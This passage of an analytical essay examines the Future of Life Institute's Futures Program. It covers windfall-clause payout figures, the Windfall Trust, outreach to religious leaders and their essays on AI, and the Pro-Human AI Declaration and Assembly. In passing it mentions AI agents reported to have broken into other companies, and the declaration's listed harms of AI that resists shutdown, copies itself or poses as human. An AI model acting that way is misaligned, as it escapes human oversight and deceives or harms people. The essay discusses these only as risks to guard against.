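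The Future of Life Institute suggests profits of 1 percent of world output as a possible trigger. In a world with annual output of $120 trillion and 8 billion people, that would be $1.2 trillion a year, or $150 per person, if the company gave away all of it and distribution cost nothing.

A company would actually give away much less. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a scale that works like income tax. The company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of the profits between there and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of the next slice, up to 10 percent of output, and half of anything above that. With the same round figures, the results are:

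| Annual profit as a share of world output | Profit | Amount owed | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $120 billion | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | $1.2 trillion | $10.8 billion | $1.35 |
| 5% | $6 trillion | $971 billion | $121 |
| 10% | $12 trillion | $2.17 trillion | $271 |

A company with profits equal to 1 percent of world output would keep more than 99 percent of them, and everyone else would get $1.35 each. Even at 10 percent of world output, the payment would be far less than a wage in a rich country. It would matter far more if it went to the poorest first. At 5 percent, the poorest tenth of humanity, 800 million people, would get about $1,200 each.

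Governments could tax windfall profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that a tax might be better overall, but they point out that a clause can send money abroad and needs only a company's consent, whereas a tax needs a political majority. They also worry that companies would avoid paying under the clause by using loopholes or accounting tricks. Even a clause agreed to in good faith might be hard to enforce in Britain, according to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post that compares English law with Delaware's.

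Javorsky said on the podcast that "a few" companies had committed to the clause, but she named none and was probably mistaken. Metaculus' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) asked whether any major AI company would do so by 2025, and the answer was no. The question didn't cover small companies or later commitments, but no signed clause seems to have been made public. The nearest equivalent was OpenAI's 2019 structure, which capped investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to OpenAI's own nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganized in 2025.

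### The Windfall Trust

A promise to give away trillions of dollars also needs a recipient. Yelizarova led FLI's work on the Windfall Trust, a planned fund that would belong to all of humanity. According to the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, a summary of one of her talks, the trust would pay a basic income to the poorest people first and gradually raise the income floor for everyone.

Her early plan was modest by comparison. She was considering several legal forms, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and a waqf, a perpetual charitable trust under Islamic law. According to notes on the Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* page for another talk, starting would cost about $100,000 if lawyers worked for free. A prototype would take a year, and a more sophisticated version more than five. She argued that the trust would be useful even if no company ever made a windfall,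 because donors could use it to fund a basic income across borders.

By late 2024 FLI was turning the project into a separate nonprofit. The trust's work has changed a good deal under its chief executive, Adrian Brown, who earlier co-founded the Centre for Public Impact, a nonprofit that works with governments. *Adrian Brown*, a speaker profile from the International Anti-Corruption Conference, calls the trust a "policy accelerator" that helps governments and other institutions prepare for lost jobs, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue.

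The Windfall Trust's main publication so far is the Windfall Policy Atlas, a collection of policy proposals. *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents it as a starting point for governments that have no plan for mass job losses. The proposals range from retraining workers to universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of wealth as well as an income. The trust also wants to help countries write their own plans. Policy in Practice, a British company whose head took part, says the trust has held an event with Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI.

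The announcement of the atlas mentions neither a windfall clause nor a fund owned by humanity. Turning to governments makes sense because no company has signed a windfall clause and governments can compel payment. But governments mostly tax and spend at home, and the clause's main advantage over a tax was that it could send money to people in countries with no AI companies to tax.

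## The religions project and the Pro-Human Assembly

Most of the Futures Program's staff work on religion now that the Windfall Trust is a separate organization. About 84 percent of people hold a traditional religion, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, yet strategic discussions of AI mostly leave religious views out. FLI says the people with power over AI either reject the idea of a god or talk about building one. It also thinks religions can contribute their experience in organizing communities and their long experience with questions about purpose and personhood.

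The 84 percent figure shows that the discussion leaves out a very large group, but not that its members want something different from AI because of their faith. In November 2024 Jones helped organize a meeting in Abuja where Nigerian Christian and Muslim leaders agreed that religious leaders should help decide their country's direction on AI. They may have had more in common with each other on that subject than with members of their own faiths in California.

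Most of Jones's work consists of such meetings. He has led or helped run workshops in Cambridge, at the Museum of the Bible in Washington, and in Nairobi, where 25 African bishops and archbishops discussed how the race to AGI was affecting their societies. In November 2025 he gave the welcoming remarks at a gathering of Latter-day Saints in Salt Lake City that a new group had coordinated with FLI's support.

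Boyd does similar work with American communities and speaks to the press. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that AI companies, above all Anthropic, were courting faith leaders. Boyd said there was "some aspect of PR to it", but also a moral obligation that the companies were recognizing late.

FLI's outreach raises a similar question, because FLI also wants religious leaders to support its positions. At a Vatican forum in October 2024, Tegmark urged the Catholic Church to distinguish clearly between helpful AI tools and the pursuit of a "digital god". A year later he joined a Vatican workshop whose participants sent Pope Leo XIV an appeal for a ban on superintelligence. FLI therefore helps religious groups express their own concerns while also asking them to adopt FLI's. It does both openly, and the groups can refuse, but outsiders may find it hard to tell which concerns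 were originally the groups' own.

People have also used the meetings to promote views that FLI itself would be unlikely to express. In May 2025 Jones moderated a panel at a Washington conference where the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore launched a letter on AI to President Trump. According to The Christian Post, the signatories of what appears to be the same letter hailed Trump as the "AI President" and said Divine Providence had chosen him to guide the technology.

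### What the essays count as a good future

FLI has published essays from six religious traditions. Each gives one person's view, and most of the writers are academics. In *On AI, Jewish Thought Has Something Distinct to Say*, Kalman (2024) thought a distinctive Jewish approach was emerging, and complained that religious thinkers were working too slowly for an industry that prizes speed. Sinai and Synapses, a religion and science group, also carries the essay. The Catholic Church has since moved faster, and Leo XIV's first encyclical, in May 2026, was about AI.

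The Hindu, Catholic, Islamic and Protestant essays describe quite different futures.

Pandya (2024), in *A Hindu Perspective on AI Risks and Opportunities*, wants AI to improve human welfare, protect the environment and advance "spiritual evolution". Better medicine and farming would count as *seva*, or selfless service. But Hindus need free will to grow spiritually, so an AI that made people's decisions for them could seriously harm them even if it improved their health. Pandya most fears that algorithms written by AI will control everything, leaving many people with no idea whether their existence makes any difference.

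*A Catholic Vision for a Positive Future* (Green, 2024) takes five values from Thomas Aquinas: survival, sustainability, life in society, education and the search for truth. Green argues that nobody can coherently deny them, because reasoning requires living people who share a society and care about truth. Even if that is right, it doesn't settle how much of each value people need or what to do when two of them conflict. Green would protect freedom of speech and conscience, but let society limit actions that threaten human survival.

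*The Future and the Artificial* (Chaudhary, 2024) describes a good future as one in which people and communities can refuse AI "without any disadvantage". That condition is very hard to meet. If a bank offers cheaper loans to customers who let an AI examine their accounts, the others are free to refuse, but they pay more to borrow. Chaudhary also objects to FLI's question of what a good future with AI looks like, because it treats AI as inevitable and leaves people only to "negotiate the terms of the surrender". The objection applies equally to the worldbuilding contest, whose rules excluded any 2045 in which humanity had decided against AGI.

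Dyer (2026), in *AI and the Protestant Vision of Spirituality, Work, and Technology*, treats AI as a gift from God that people have a duty to use well. Early Protestants saw every honest job as a calling, and Dyer fears that AI will cut people off from theirs. His model for regulation is a law in Deuteronomy that requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the roof, which makes safety the duty of the builder rather than of the people who might fall. Dyer's "AI parapets" include safety tests before release and laws to protect vulnerable people. After news that AI agents had broken into other companies, he doubted that AI developers could still be trusted to build their own parapets.

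The sharpest conflict is between Chaudhary and Dyer. If AI is a gift, as Dyer suggests, refusing it altogether looks like neglect, whereas Chaudhary thinks the freedom to refuse makes a future good. Dyer leaves some room for refusal, since being able to build a taller house does not oblige anyone to build it. Chaudhary would also have trouble with Green's wish for AI to monitor and limit unsustainable activities, because nobody can opt out of a system that monitors everyone's pollution.

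The writers also disagree about the program itself. Green "wholeheartedly" approves of FLI's attempt to revive utopian writing, while Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, warns against promised utopias of nearly effortless satisfaction.

They agree much more about the dangers. Pandya, Chaudhary and Dyer all fear that people will lose control over their own lives, and Green says that a few small groups are running an experiment on all of humanity.

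### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

FLI built a political coalition on fears like these. FLI and its allies wrote a declaration over several workshops, finished it in New Orleans in late January 2026, and released it on 4 March. FLI's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists early supporters including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, both signed. By December, 908 people and 313 organizations had endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), among them Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief.

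The religions project probably helped to assemble this coalition. Moore, an early signatory, had sat on Jones's panel in 2025. G20 Interfaith's *Keep the Future Human* describes the New Orleans meeting from a religious participant's perspective. However, Moore was already active on AI, so he might have signed anyway.

The preamble to the January text of the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contrasts two paths. On one, a "race to replace", companies replace workers, carers and companions with machines, and power concentrates in unaccountable institutions. On the "better path", AI tools that people can trust and control strengthen families, protect liberty and help create health and prosperity. In that version, FLI alone signed the preamble. The other signatories agreed only with the "spirit" of the 33 principles that follow, so the declaration's fullest description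 of a good future was FLI's own.

The principles come under five headings. Some describe a future to aim for and others a harm to stop, while a third group consists of safeguards:

| Heading | Future to aim for | Safeguards | Harms to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | People choose what to delegate to AI, and can understand and override it | Off-switches, independent oversight, honesty about what systems can do | A race to superintelligence; AI that copies or improves itself, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction |
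| Avoiding concentration of power | Shared prosperity, AI that solves real problems, democratic decisions about major changes | None | Monopolies, bailouts and exemptions for AI companies, irreversible loss of humanity's options |
| Protecting the human experience | None | Safety tests for chatbots, labels on AI content | Replacing family and friends, exploiting children or stunting their growth, AI that poses as human, addiction |
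| Human agency and liberty | Power over one's own data, AI that makes its users more capable | Transparent and accountable AI | Legal personhood for AI, limits on freedom, exploiting users' emotions |
| Responsibility of AI companies | None | Legal liability, criminal penalties for some executives, independent standards, explanations of failures, loyal AI in the professions | Using AI to escape liability, company influence over the rules |

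By this count, seven principles describe a future to aim for, 11 are safeguards, and 15 forbid a harm. A few could fit another category. The "Right to Grow", for instance, forbids companies to stunt children's development, but it depends on some idea of a good childhood. Even the seven aims leave most of the future undescribed. The declaration calls for shared prosperity, for example, but doesn't specify who would pay or how much.

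One safeguard would hold an AI that does the work of a doctor, lawyer, therapist or financial adviser to the same fiduciary duties as the human professional. This resembles an idea from FLI's earlier worldbuilding, in which participants in the 2019 summit imagined personal assistants in 2045 with such duties. The new principle is narrower, because it covers only professional work, but it puts the idea in a form that a legislature could enact. FLI does not trace the principle to the summit.

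The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, endorsed the declaration's spirit and attached a statement. It wanted the debate to center on work, which it called an essential part of human dignity, and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Chaudhary had made the same complaint about inevitability from a very different starting point. The declaration's preamble warns about lost jobs, but none of the 33 principles directly protects jobs.

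FLI also commissioned a poll of 1,004 likely voters. Eighty percent preferred keeping humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, and 10 percent preferred fast, lightly regulated AI. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that the fast option did not win a majority of either Trump voters or Harris voters on any issue. However, few people will vote against humans being in charge, so the question provides little evidence about the future those voters want.

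### The Assembly

The Pro-Human Assembly followed in Washington on 15 September. FLI says it built on the declaration and that more than 650 leaders and advocates attended. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) described its purpose as persuading Congress to move faster on AI.

*Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Sanders told the audience AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill with the same aims that month, and Casar called for an end to the AI arms race at the Assembly, according to *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (Common Dreams, 2026).

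Bannon thought Congress would take too long and wanted Trump to act by executive order or similar means. He also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips. Sanders and Bannon agreed that unrestrained AI is dangerous and that Washington is too slow, and *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* (Barrett, 2026) treated this agreement as the news. But they disagreed about what to do with China. A chip ban might push Xi towards a treaty, or it might convince him that the United States wants to win the race rather than end it.

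Both men were also appealing to a president who wanted AI to accelerate, as CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* (2026) pointed out.

The Future of Life Institute lists the declaration only under communications, but it lists the Assembly under both communications and futures. It is unclear what Javorsky, Jones and Boyd did at the event. Aguirre attended, but he is not on the program's team. The double listing shows that FLI connects the Assembly with the program's work, and is weak evidence that the program shaped the event itself.

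### Common ground or common enemy

By late 2026 FLI's slogan was "Fighting for a human future". The phrase can mean that FLI is fighting to reach a future it has in mind, or that it is mainly fighting the companies that threaten the present.

There is some evidence that the hopeful vision gives the coalition its common ground. When FLI released the declaration, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies promised "a bright future" if AI served families, workers and the common good. Tegmark told reporters that AI offered "incredible opportunities to help humanity flourish", according to a story carried by Dawn. People who disagree about almost everything else signed principles about shared prosperity and democratic control.

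By contrast, the campaign's public messages focus more on criticizing AI companies than on the better path. FLI planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements under the name "Protect What's Human", twice what it offered in its largest call for research on power concentration. The campaign group Ekō turned the declaration into a mass petition. Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* opens with an attack on Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and the better path appears much further down, in a reply to people who call themselves "anti-AI". After the midterm elections, Kleinman, FLI's head of US policy, declared in *Statement* (2026) that the pro-human movement was winning. He mentioned tools that improve people's lives only when criticizing AI companies for building something else.

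When Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported some critics' view that talk of doom is another form of hype for the AI industry, and that society should concentrate on AI's effects at a human scale. These critics were objecting to the ban and did not name FLI's coalition, and FLI does not seem to have answered them directly. The declaration is a partial answer, since most of its principles concern issues such as children, jobs, privacy and liability. The criticism applies more to the speeches by Sanders and Bannon, whose main demands included a pause and a superintelligence ban.

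On balance, opposition holds the coalition together better than the vision does. Sanders and Bannon can both oppose superintelligence without agreeing on taxes, religion or the family, and a detailed picture of 2045 would force them to discuss all three. The religious essays have the same pattern of shared fears and different hopes. The coalition can therefore stay broad only if its vision stays vague. A vague vision also suits Javorsky's wish to keep many futures open, because people can agree to forbid an irreversible mistake without first agreeing on how to live.

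But a coalition of this kind doesn't supply the detailed and attractive picture of a future with AI that FLI originally said was missing. The Futures Program still works on that picture separately. It published Javorsky's cancer essay three weeks after the declaration, and Dyer's essay appeared five days before the Assembly. Some of the constructive work takes place outside the program. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate alliance of more than 50 organizations that Aguirre co-founded, plans to design an architecture for safe, open and fair AI systems and to create demand for them. It is also developing campaign messages that "move people from concern to action".
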